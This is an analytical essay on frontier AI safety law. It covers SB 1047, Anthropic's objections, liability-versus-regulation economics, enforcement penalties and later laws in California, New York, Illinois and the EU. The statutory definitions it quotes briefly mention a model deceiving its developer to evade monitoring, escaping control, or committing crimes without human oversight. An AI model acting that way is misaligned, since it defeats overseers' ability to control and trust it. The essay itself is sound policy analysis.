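Anthropic's doubts came partly from ambiguities it had found in its own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, which was the first of its kind in the industry and less than a year old in July 2024. Officials who had never built a frontier model would presumably have found it even harder to write rules for every developer.

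A bad rule could also last for years. Anthropic compared safety plans to "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules might lock the industry into poor practices. Suppose the state required a fixed set of biology questions, and researchers then found that a little extra training brings out dangerous abilities that the questions don't detect. Developers would have to keep running the old test, and a company short of staff might put off testing models after such training.

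The July bill required developers to describe their tests before training began, in enough detail for others to repeat them. Anthropic thought it impractical to specify every test that far ahead, because training can take several months. It also noted that the draft could be read as barring outside experts from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Better drafting could have fixed both problems, but they show how a rule meant to improve testing can hinder it.

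The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that auditors and the companies they audited would both struggle because there were no standardized measures of AI safety. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a company took reasonable care, but much less of one for an auditor who only has to check that the company ran the tests it had promised.

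The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. The Chamber gave few details, but it thought compliance might be impossible for open-source models because they change often.

### Vague duties and official discretion

A legislature can avoid writing a bad test into law by imposing a broad duty, but then officials and judges have more to decide. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill barely defined "reasonable assurance". Courts might clarify the phrase over time, but the firm expected a "chilling effect" until they did. It also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk in their compliance certificates, which would make the certificates less informative.

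Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz distrusted the proposed Frontier Model Division. Anthropic feared that the Division's broad mandate would let its opinions or political agenda shape the rules, at the expense of start-ups and independent developers. Andreessen Horowitz objected that, from 2027, the Division could change the definition of a covered model with almost no limits. The Division's guidance would not have been binding, but the firm pointed out that courts often treat official guidance as evidence of what is reasonable. A developer of open-source models could therefore have ended up in court for using a different method.

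The legislature addressed part of this objection in August when it removed the Division from the bill and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". But the attorney general would still have chosen whom to sue. A lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins, and a small company might have changed its methods to avoid one.

### Three replies

The lock-in objection applies more to detailed rules than to a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable care changes as knowledge improves. A judge would ask what a reasonable developer would have done at the time, so the legislature would not need to amend the law whenever researchers invented a better test. But a standard that keeps up with research is also harder to predict, which strengthens the complaint about vagueness. SB 1047 compromised by combining clear duties, such as hiring an auditor, with a general duty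 of reasonable care.

Another reply is that the state can hold companies to their own plans without taking an official view on which test is best. Anthropic accepted this kind of enforcement. It noted that 16 companies had committed to publishing safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that it had found its own policy a reasonable burden over two major product launches. The European Union has taken a similar approach with its code of practice for AI developers. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the European Commission intends to focus on whether companies that signed the code are following it.

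A company held only to its own promises can promise very little. Anthropic warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Penalties for broken promises might also encourage companies to make vaguer ones. The state would need to require some minimum content, and would then have to decide what it should be.

The last reply is that the danger could arrive before best practice settles. In August 2024, Anthropic thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. On those estimates, the gap could be a year. Anthropic wanted to cover it with incentives such as liability, private regulators or insurance, but liability is a poor substitute for rules if the danger is a catastrophe too large for the developer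 to pay for.

### The forecast of two to three years

Anthropic's forecast was for a period that began in August 2026, but it was conditional. Anthropic thought prescriptive rules would make more sense once best practices were better established, as they are in the aerospace and car industries.

Aerospace engineers and car makers learned a great deal from crashes, but frontier AI regulators have few accidents from which to learn which precautions work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* noted in December 2025 that frontier AI was not yet causing frequent disasters.

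Ramakrishnan (2026) argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that regulation before harm was urgently necessary, and that liability after harm was inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. Ramakrishnan found this especially worrying because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. The article proposed that government bodies or neutral experts make sure developers investigate and reduce those risks properly. These overseers could do so without a settled list of correct tests, so the argument supports earlier oversight but does not show that the science has matured.

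The forecast is more plausible for some precautions than for others. Companies in many industries have long protected valuable files from thieves, and a rule about securing model weights could be based on that experience. There is much less experience to guide a rule about how to prove that a model can't help with a biological weapon.

### Shavell's four factors

Economists had studied the general choice between regulation and liability long before SB 1047. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a journal published in 1984, Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better:

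1. whether the government or the private parties know more about the risk;
2. whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it;
3. how likely they are to escape a lawsuit;
4. how much each system costs to run.

The gap in knowledge between developers and regulators mostly favors liability. In Shavell's example, a person cutting down a tree in the backyard knows far better than any official whether it might fall on the neighbor's garage. AI developers have a similar advantage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged it likely that they have much better information and expertise than regulators, and that some of their knowledge would be hard to share even if the law required it. Several governments had set up AI safety institutes to narrow the gap.

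However, the state does not always need the developer's expertise, as the case of a skipped test shows. It may even have information that developers lack, such as secret intelligence about a group trying to build a weapon.

**Ability to pay** favors regulation when the possible harm exceeds a developer's assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, in which companies take too little care because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. A developer worth $50 billion could pay for the damage from a $500 million cyberattack, so this factor gives the state little reason to act early against it.

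**The chance of escaping a lawsuit** also favors regulation, at least for misuse. Shavell contrasted a damaged garage, which has an obvious cause, with lung cancer that might have come from a workplace, from X-rays or from neither. The cause of an attack by someone using a downloaded model could also be hard to trace.

**Administrative cost** usually favors liability, because courts have nothing to do unless there is harm, whereas a regulator has to check on everyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, returned to this difference between the two systems. But few companies can afford to develop frontier AI. If checking each of ten developers cost $20 million a year, the total would be $200 million, while the $1 billion safeguards from the earlier example would cut one developer's expected harm by $4 billion. (The inspection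 cost is invented too.)

Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that victims receive only about half of the money courts award, with the rest going to lawyers and other expenses. The American program for vaccine injuries, which avoids ordinary lawsuits, delivers an estimated 85 percent to victims.

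For the worst AI catastrophes, the main argument for liability is that developers know more than the state, which is a good reason for the state to be modest in what it requires.

### A minimum standard combined with liability

A legislature does not have to choose one method. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed when it is better to combine them. In his model, a company spends *x* on care, which leaves it with a chance *p*(*x*) of causing harm *h*. The best amount of care for society minimizes the total cost:

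*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under liability alone, the company minimizes its own cost instead:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A company takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit after an accident or lacks the assets to pay for all the harm. Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits or the company's assets, but the regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little.

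Shavell illustrated this with companies that could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation were the only method, the best standard would require each to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results for different levels of assets and chances of a lawsuit.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if the two are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
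| $80,000 | 90 percent | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65 percent | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50 percent | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first case, a low minimum is enough because liability leads most companies to do more. Only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm stay at the minimum. In the last case, liability is so weak that no company does more than the minimum, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

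A large AI developer might resemble the first case when facing a $500 million cyberattack, but would resemble the last when facing the worst catastrophes. In the model, regulation also works better when companies pose similar risks, because one standard then suits them all. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could study each one separately.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine the methods, which applies even if companies can always pay and victims always sue. They considered a negligence rule where a company does not know how much care a court will later demand. In their model, set out in a working paper with the same title (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), extra care helps the company by making accidents less costly and a court less likely to find it negligent.

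Suppose a developer could pay for any catastrophe, and an extra $1 billion safeguard would cut the expected harm from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. The developer should buy it. But if the legal standard is very vague, the safeguard might reduce the chance of a negligence finding only from 50 to 49 percent. The developer's expected liability would then fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.7 billion. Because that saving is less than $1 billion, the developer would not buy the safeguard.

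A clearer standard could instead lead the developer to take too much care. If the safeguard cut the chance of a negligence finding from 90 to 10 percent, the developer would save more than $4 billion. It might even buy a useless safeguard that impressed judges. Kolstad and colleagues showed that great uncertainty about the legal standard leads to too little care, and slight uncertainty leads to too much.

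A minimum standard helps with the first problem because a company knows that no court will accept less. In the vague case, suppose a new law rules out the most lenient 30 percent of the standards a court might have chosen, and the developer already meets the new minimum. The chance of a negligence finding is then about 71 percent without the safeguard and 70 percent with it. Buying the safeguard saves the developer about $1.1 billion, so it does so although the law does not require it. Because a minimum can lead developers to take more care than it requires, the best minimum is lower than the best level of care.

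The result matters for Anthropic's argument because its proposal also relied on courts to judge reasonable care after a catastrophe. If nobody yet knows what good practice is, developers can't predict how courts will judge them either. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this uncertainty.

Their conclusion depended on the regulator choosing the minimum standard without error and enforcing it with certainty, and they acknowledged that the case would be more complicated otherwise. If companies already took too much care, a minimum standard would make things worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that the argument needed a further assumption, which they considered mild.

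Anthropic's July proposal was close to such a combination, but it would have let a company put anything in its plan, so it would have guaranteed almost no actual safety.

### The size of the fine

A fine deters a violation if

*d* × *F* > *c*

where *d* is the chance that the state finds and proves the violation, *F* is the fine, and *c* is what the company saves by breaking the rule. If the rule requires the $1 billion safeguards and the state catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $2 billion. The developer worth $50 billion could pay that, although it could never pay for the $500 billion catastrophe.

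The table compares the fine needed with SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation, which was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

| Chance of catching the violation | Fine must exceed | Computing cost at which the 10 percent limit reaches that fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 50 percent | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $100 billion |
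| 2 percent | $50 billion | $500 billion |

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the state could have collected at most $20 million, a hundredth of the $2 billion needed. This penalty would have been 0.04 percent of the developer's value, though Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive". If the developer had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have deterred only violations that saved less than $10 million. That might have been enough to make a company hire an auditor or run a routine test, but not buy expensive safeguards. After August, the state could not have collected even this much without harm or an imminent risk.

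Liability reduces the fine needed. The safeguards would already save this developer $400 million in expected damages, so the fine has to make up only the remaining $600 million. With a 50% chance of catching the violation, a fine of just over $1.2 billion would be enough.

Deterrence depends as much on the chance of detection as on the size of the fine. If the state caught only 1 percent of violations, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter them, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Audits and whistleblowers could therefore deter violations more than a higher maximum fine would.

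Large fines also make official mistakes more expensive. If the state wrongly decided that the safeguards were necessary, the threat of a $2 billion fine would push the developer to waste $1 billion on them. A maximum of $20 million would have limited the waste, but only because companies could have afforded to break the rule and pay the fine.

### Stopping a release

The power to halt a release does not depend on the cost of computing. Suppose a developer's new model would earn $250 million in profit a month but lacks safeguards, and the state has an even chance of discovering this just before release. If it does, a judge orders the developer to wait until the safeguards are in place.

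A developer caught skipping the safeguards has to buy them anyway and also loses profit because of the delay. Skipping them is a bad bet if the delay costs more than $1 billion, which takes just over four months. That threshold is half the $2 billion fine because the developer no longer keeps the $1 billion it tried to save.

An order can also reduce the danger when the threat of it fails to deter. If the delay would last only a month, the developer might risk skipping the safeguards. The state would catch the omission half the time and the developer would then have to add them, so the average chance of a catastrophe would fall from 1 percent to 0.6 percent and the expected harm from $5 billion to $3 billion. A $20 million fine would leave the expected harm at $5 billion if the company could pay it and still not add the safeguards.

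The threat of losing several months of sales can deter managers even if they think the danger is imaginary. But it depends on the state finding out in time, and because SB 1047 required no advance notice of a release, the chance of that is probably below 50%.

In this example, an order that wrongly stopped a release for four months would cost the developer $1 billion and deprive the public of a useful model. Andreessen Horowitz also worried that start-ups building products on a covered model could suddenly lose access to it. That is a stronger argument against withdrawing a model than against delaying a new one.

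The objection that the science is immature matters little when an order only requires a company to run a test it promised. It matters much more when the company has run every promised test and the attorney general still thinks the risk is unreasonable, because a judge then has to settle a scientific disagreement with perhaps billions of dollars at stake.

### Random workplace inspections in California

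There is good evidence from workplace safety that enforcement before harm can prevent injuries. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used this random selection to measure the inspections' effects in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*.

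Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident. Those workplaces may have lasting safety problems, which would make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, which makes inspections look helpful even if they have no effect.

Levine and colleagues compared 409 inspected companies with 409 others in the same industries and regions of the state, choosing those closest in number of employees when they could. All had a single site and at least ten employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can then show more injuries even if the workplace has become safer.

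Levine (2012) summarized the results for a congressional committee, in testimony with the same title:

- Inspected companies had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had.
- The cost of their injuries fell by 26 percent.
- The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.
- By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. The difference was small enough to be chance.

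There was no detectable loss of jobs, pay or sales, though the sales estimate was imprecise and could not rule out a fall of about 8 percent. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, but the figure relied on an insurance company's survey of the indirect costs of accidents.

Levine called the study a randomized controlled trial. The US Department of Labor disagreed in its review and rated the evidence "moderate". The inspecting agency had chosen companies at random, but the researchers did not know which companies had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. That group might have included companies that the agency had selected but never inspected. The department was still confident that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends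 beforehand.

The study also gives some support for combining regulation with liability. California employers must insure their workers against injury, so these companies already had some financial reason to prevent accidents, and inspections still made a difference.

The Cal/OSHA evidence is less helpful on whether the state can write good rules for a new technology, because the inspectors enforced existing rules about familiar dangers. Levine argued that if those rules had been badly designed, the inspections would have cost companies a lot and prevented few injuries. That inference is reasonable for workplace safety, but it is not evidence about rules for AI.

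Rare catastrophes would also be much harder to study. If ten AI developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be ten catastrophes in a century on average. If inspections reduced them by 9.4 percent, there would be about nine, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. A regulator could therefore enforce a useless rule for decades without finding out.

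Researchers could instead use narrower measures. The state could inspect developers' security at random times and count how many weaknesses remained a year later, or check how often companies had skipped a promised test. Even these results would be uncertain because there are so few developers, and they would not show how much each weakness added to the risk of a catastrophe.

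## Penalties without harm in the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols, with clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors".

Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to cover. The bill used cost and computing power, but he thought smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data.

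Newsom's veto message did not mention the attorney general, the civil penalties or the harm condition. The condition was publicly known, since on the day of the veto the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a bill that made developers liable for harm or imminent threats. Newsom did not call the condition too weak or the power to seek injunctions too strong, and the "severe consequences" he called for could come before or after harm. The veto is therefore poor evidence for either side of the argument about the timing of enforcement.

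Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said he looked forward to working with the governor's AI safety group on safeguards while there was still a chance to act before a catastrophe.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Like the vetoed bill, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it drops the $100 million cost requirement. Newsom had objected to this kind of threshold in the vetoed bill, but perhaps he minded it less in SB 53 because the new law required much less of developers.

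### What California can penalize under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that:

1. fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements;
2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its frontier AI framework;
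3. fails to report a critical safety incident;
4. fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

A frontier AI framework is the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, much like the safety and security protocol in SB 1047. The penalty clause does not require harm. Penalties depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A developer does not break the rule on false statements if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

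A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

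A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause names only the large ones. A start-up that had raised $300 million from investors, spent it all on training and sold almost nothing could lie about the dangers of its model without owing this penalty. (The state might still be able to use its general laws against deceptive business practices.)

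Under SB 53, a company that skips a biological weapons test promised in its framework, as in the earlier example, can owe up to $1 million even if nobody is harmed. The attorney general needs little more than the framework and the company's records to prove the case. Falsely claiming to have run the test is another violation.

So California now has the pre-harm enforcement that the August 2024 amendments removed from SB 1047, at least for broken promises. The penalty is much smaller than under the April 2024 bill, which would have allowed $10 million for the same skipped test.

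If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty deters only violations that save it less than $500,000. To deter a company from leaving out the $1 billion safeguards in the earlier example, the state would have to count more than 2,000 violations. SB 53 does not explain how to count them. The attorney general could argue that every skipped test is a violation, or even every day the company offers the untested model, but the penalty clause does not mention days. Bad publicity might worry a large developer more than the fine.

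### Incidents and injunctions

The penalty clause has no harm condition, but the definition of a critical safety incident partly restores one. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk turned into actual harm. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

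Stolen model weights are the clearest example. SB 1047's reporting duty could cover a theft that had hurt nobody. Under SB 53, a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report other thefts to the state. The attorney general could still seek a penalty if the developer had ignored the security measures in its framework.

The state might learn of a violation from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but its new protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a salesperson who overheard that a test had been skipped, would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. Large developers must also write their own summaries of the catastrophic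 risks from models they use internally and send them to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

SB 53 also gives the attorney general no express power to seek an injunction over an unsafe release. Its only injunction provisions cover employees who suffer retaliation. This is much narrower than the final text of SB 1047, which allowed injunctions for any violation.

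The attorney general may still be able to seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows them against unlawful business practices in general. A developer would reply that the legislature chose not to provide for injunctions here, since it wrote an injunction clause for whistleblowers. The state seems to have the better argument, because SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under other laws. But an injunction would only make a company obey SB 53, for example by running a test it promised in its framework, and could not make the company adopt a better framework.

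### A weak plan, faithfully followed

SB 53 contains no general duty to make a model safe. It doesn't require reasonable care or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature declared in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not make this a duty.

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased weights. A framework that left out any of the ten would not comply, but the law does not specify how cautious a threshold must be or how well a protection must work.

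Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend six weeks testing whether each model can help with biological weapons. Another promises that two employees will ask the model 20 questions, and that managers will then weigh the answers against the benefits of release. If the first developer runs late and gives its experts only five weeks, it can owe up to $1 million. The second owes nothing if it does what it promised, even though it knows far less about what its model can do.

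A judge would probably impose a small penalty for the missing week, because the amount depends on severity. Still, a developer faces the least legal risk if its framework promises little.

A developer can also weaken its framework later, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose it drops the six-week test on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later. The company would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. The attorney general would answer that the law requires developers to publish the framework they comply with, so an unpublished change cannot excuse a failure to follow the published version. The 30-day period gives the company some support, because it suggests that a change can take effect before it is published. Hiding the change would still be risky, since a large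 developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release.

There are good reasons for such a limited law. Officials do not have to decide which test is best. The law is also close to Anthropic's 2024 proposal to limit pre-harm enforcement largely to honesty and publication, although it lacks the exception Anthropic would have made for imminent catastrophic risks. A published plan also lets outsiders compare developers. If a catastrophe happened, the 20-question test would look inadequate beside a competitor's six weeks of testing. Victims could use that comparison in an ordinary negligence suit, which SB 53 leaves available, but only after the harm.

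### New York before the governor's changes

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," and required appropriate safeguards against such a risk. A developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could therefore have broken the law.

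The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, and the attorney general could also ask for an injunction. Neither remedy depended on harm. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same maximums for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, but these fixed amounts would not have grown with the size of the model.

The ban covered some internal use as well as public release, because "deploying" a model included using it for anything other than training or evaluating models or complying with the law. A developer that let a dangerous model run the developer's own computer systems could have broken the ban before any customer had access to the model.

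Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime. Under the bill, a developer was responsible for harm other people caused with its model only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's act was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

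These limits would have mattered in the earlier case of a model that helps with a biological weapon. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have asked for both a penalty and an order without showing an imminent risk. But the developer would have argued that the harm was not its responsibility because an attack was possible but not probable. Nobody has good estimates of how likely such an attack is, so the state might have struggled to answer. That would have made the ban hard to enforce in the kind of case it was written for.

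### New York after the chapter amendments

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, the enactment date listed in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would soon pass agreed revisions, known in New York as chapter amendments. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025) reported that she had spent the previous few weeks negotiating such changes to various bills.

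According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act was almost word for word California's SB 53. She treated it as her best offer, but legislators found it too weak to accept and eventually persuaded her to strengthen it. The bill with the agreed changes, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January, repealed the entire original act and replaced it with a new one. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that Hochul had signed the bill. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

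The current law contains no ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no duty to install appropriate safeguards and no injunction clause. The attorney general can seek penalties for the same four kinds of breach as in California, again whether or not the breach caused harm. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the amounts in the June bill. AGORA's summary of the original act mentions a prohibition on dangerous deployments, so it is not a reliable guide to the current law.

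The new act is still somewhat stricter than SB 53:

- A developer has to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. However, New York adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so a theft of weights that has hurt nobody is no longer reportable there either.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them.
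- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, and it can consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

The office could discourage vague frameworks, for example by asking for more information about how a company chose its thresholds. It probably could not order a company to adopt a stricter threshold, because the act gives it no safety standard to enforce.

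One restriction on deployment survived, but it is administrative. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, which is about what the model in the earlier example, at $250 million a month, would earn in ten seconds.

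New York therefore prohibits releasing a model without an up-to-date list of addresses, but no longer prohibits releasing one that is unreasonably dangerous. As in California, a more general law might help with enforcement. New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and the new act preserved existing remedies. A court could use the Executive Law to enforce the filing rule or to make a developer follow its framework, but not to enforce the repealed ban.

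### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois followed the same model and added a requirement for independent audits. SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide to the act, identified Illinois as the first state to require such audits of frontier developers.

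The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. It must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general, who can ask for a fuller one.

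The penalty clause in the version that the Illinois General Assembly passed covers the four breaches from California and New York, plus failure to have the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the maximum fines match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The clause doesn't require harm, so a developer that never hires an auditor can owe $1 million immediately. The fine is low enough that a company might save money by paying it if the audit were expensive or likely to reveal something worse, but everyone would see that there was no report.

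Audits make the other penalties more effective by raising the chance of getting caught. If an auditor increased that chance from 10 percent to 90 percent, a $1 million penalty would deter skipped tests and similar breaches that saved up to $900,000, instead of only those that saved up to $100,000. The higher chance of getting caught makes no difference to a company deciding whether to spend $1 billion on safeguards it never promised.

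The audit also doesn't have to cover whether a framework is any good, so the developer with the 20-question test could pass every year. Because audits are annual, the auditor may discover a skipped test many months after the model's release, when a penalty is still possible but the test can no longer affect the release decision.

In Illinois, the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Until then, the attorney general can enforce the rules on incident reports, transparency reports and false statements about catastrophic risk, but probably can't penalize a developer for breaking its framework. As in New York, a developer also needs a disclosure statement before deploying a model and can owe $1,000 a day without one. This requirement applies from 2027.

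### A federal bill to block deployment

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill that went much further, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy run a program to evaluate the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these obligations. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, whether or not any harm had occurred.

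The ban depends on whether a developer takes part in the program. One that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly in testing, unless Congress later gave the department more power. The bill would let the government see a model before the public did, which would solve a problem that the state laws leave open, but it would not by itself let the government refuse permission to release it.

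The daily penalty is a thousand times the one in New York and Illinois for a missing disclosure statement. But a company whose model earned $250 million a month could still make money after paying the minimum of about $30 million a month. To prevent that, the government would have to ask for more than the minimum or persuade a court to enforce the ban directly.

### An Illinois bill to limit liability

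Another Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would reduce enforcement after harm without adding any before it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had:

1. published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
2. published a report on its risk assessments when it released the model.

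The protocol would have to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, thresholds, protections and security. A developer could skip even these steps if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for such models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models under an agreement.

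This would remove liability for carelessness. In the earlier example, the threat of damages made the $1 billion safeguards worth $400 million to a developer with $50 billion to lose. Under SB 3444, if the developer published and followed a protocol without the safeguards, adding them would save it nothing in damages unless a court considered their omission reckless. The developer would have a strong incentive to publish a protocol, but not to make it demanding.

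The protection would also cover only very large harms. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain crimes by an unsupervised model. If a careless developer's model helped someone seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, the victims could sue under ordinary law, but if the number reached 100, the developer could escape liability altogether. A rule meant to make developers more careful about catastrophes would therefore make them less careful.

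Another weakness is that the developer would need to have followed its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the company will monitor for critical harm after release, but on a literal reading, a company that stopped monitoring the day after release would keep its protection.

SB 3444 did not create civil penalties for developers that published nothing. They would remain liable under existing law. The bill prohibited false statements in the certificate a developer would file if it had made an agreement with a federal agency, but it set no penalty for them.

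### The European Union

European officials have much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It can evaluate a model, tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if no one has been hurt. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the major risks they pose, so following a weak plan would not necessarily be a defense. The Commission has to make the kind of scientific judgment that California left to developers, and it has not had these powers long enough to show how well it can do this.

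### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Conduct punished | Harm condition | Maximum penalty | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Breach of the developer's duties, including releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Harm or imminent risk, for the main penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | Injunction for any violation |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of own framework | None, but most reportable incidents involve harm | $1 million per violation | None stated; possibly an injunction under general law |
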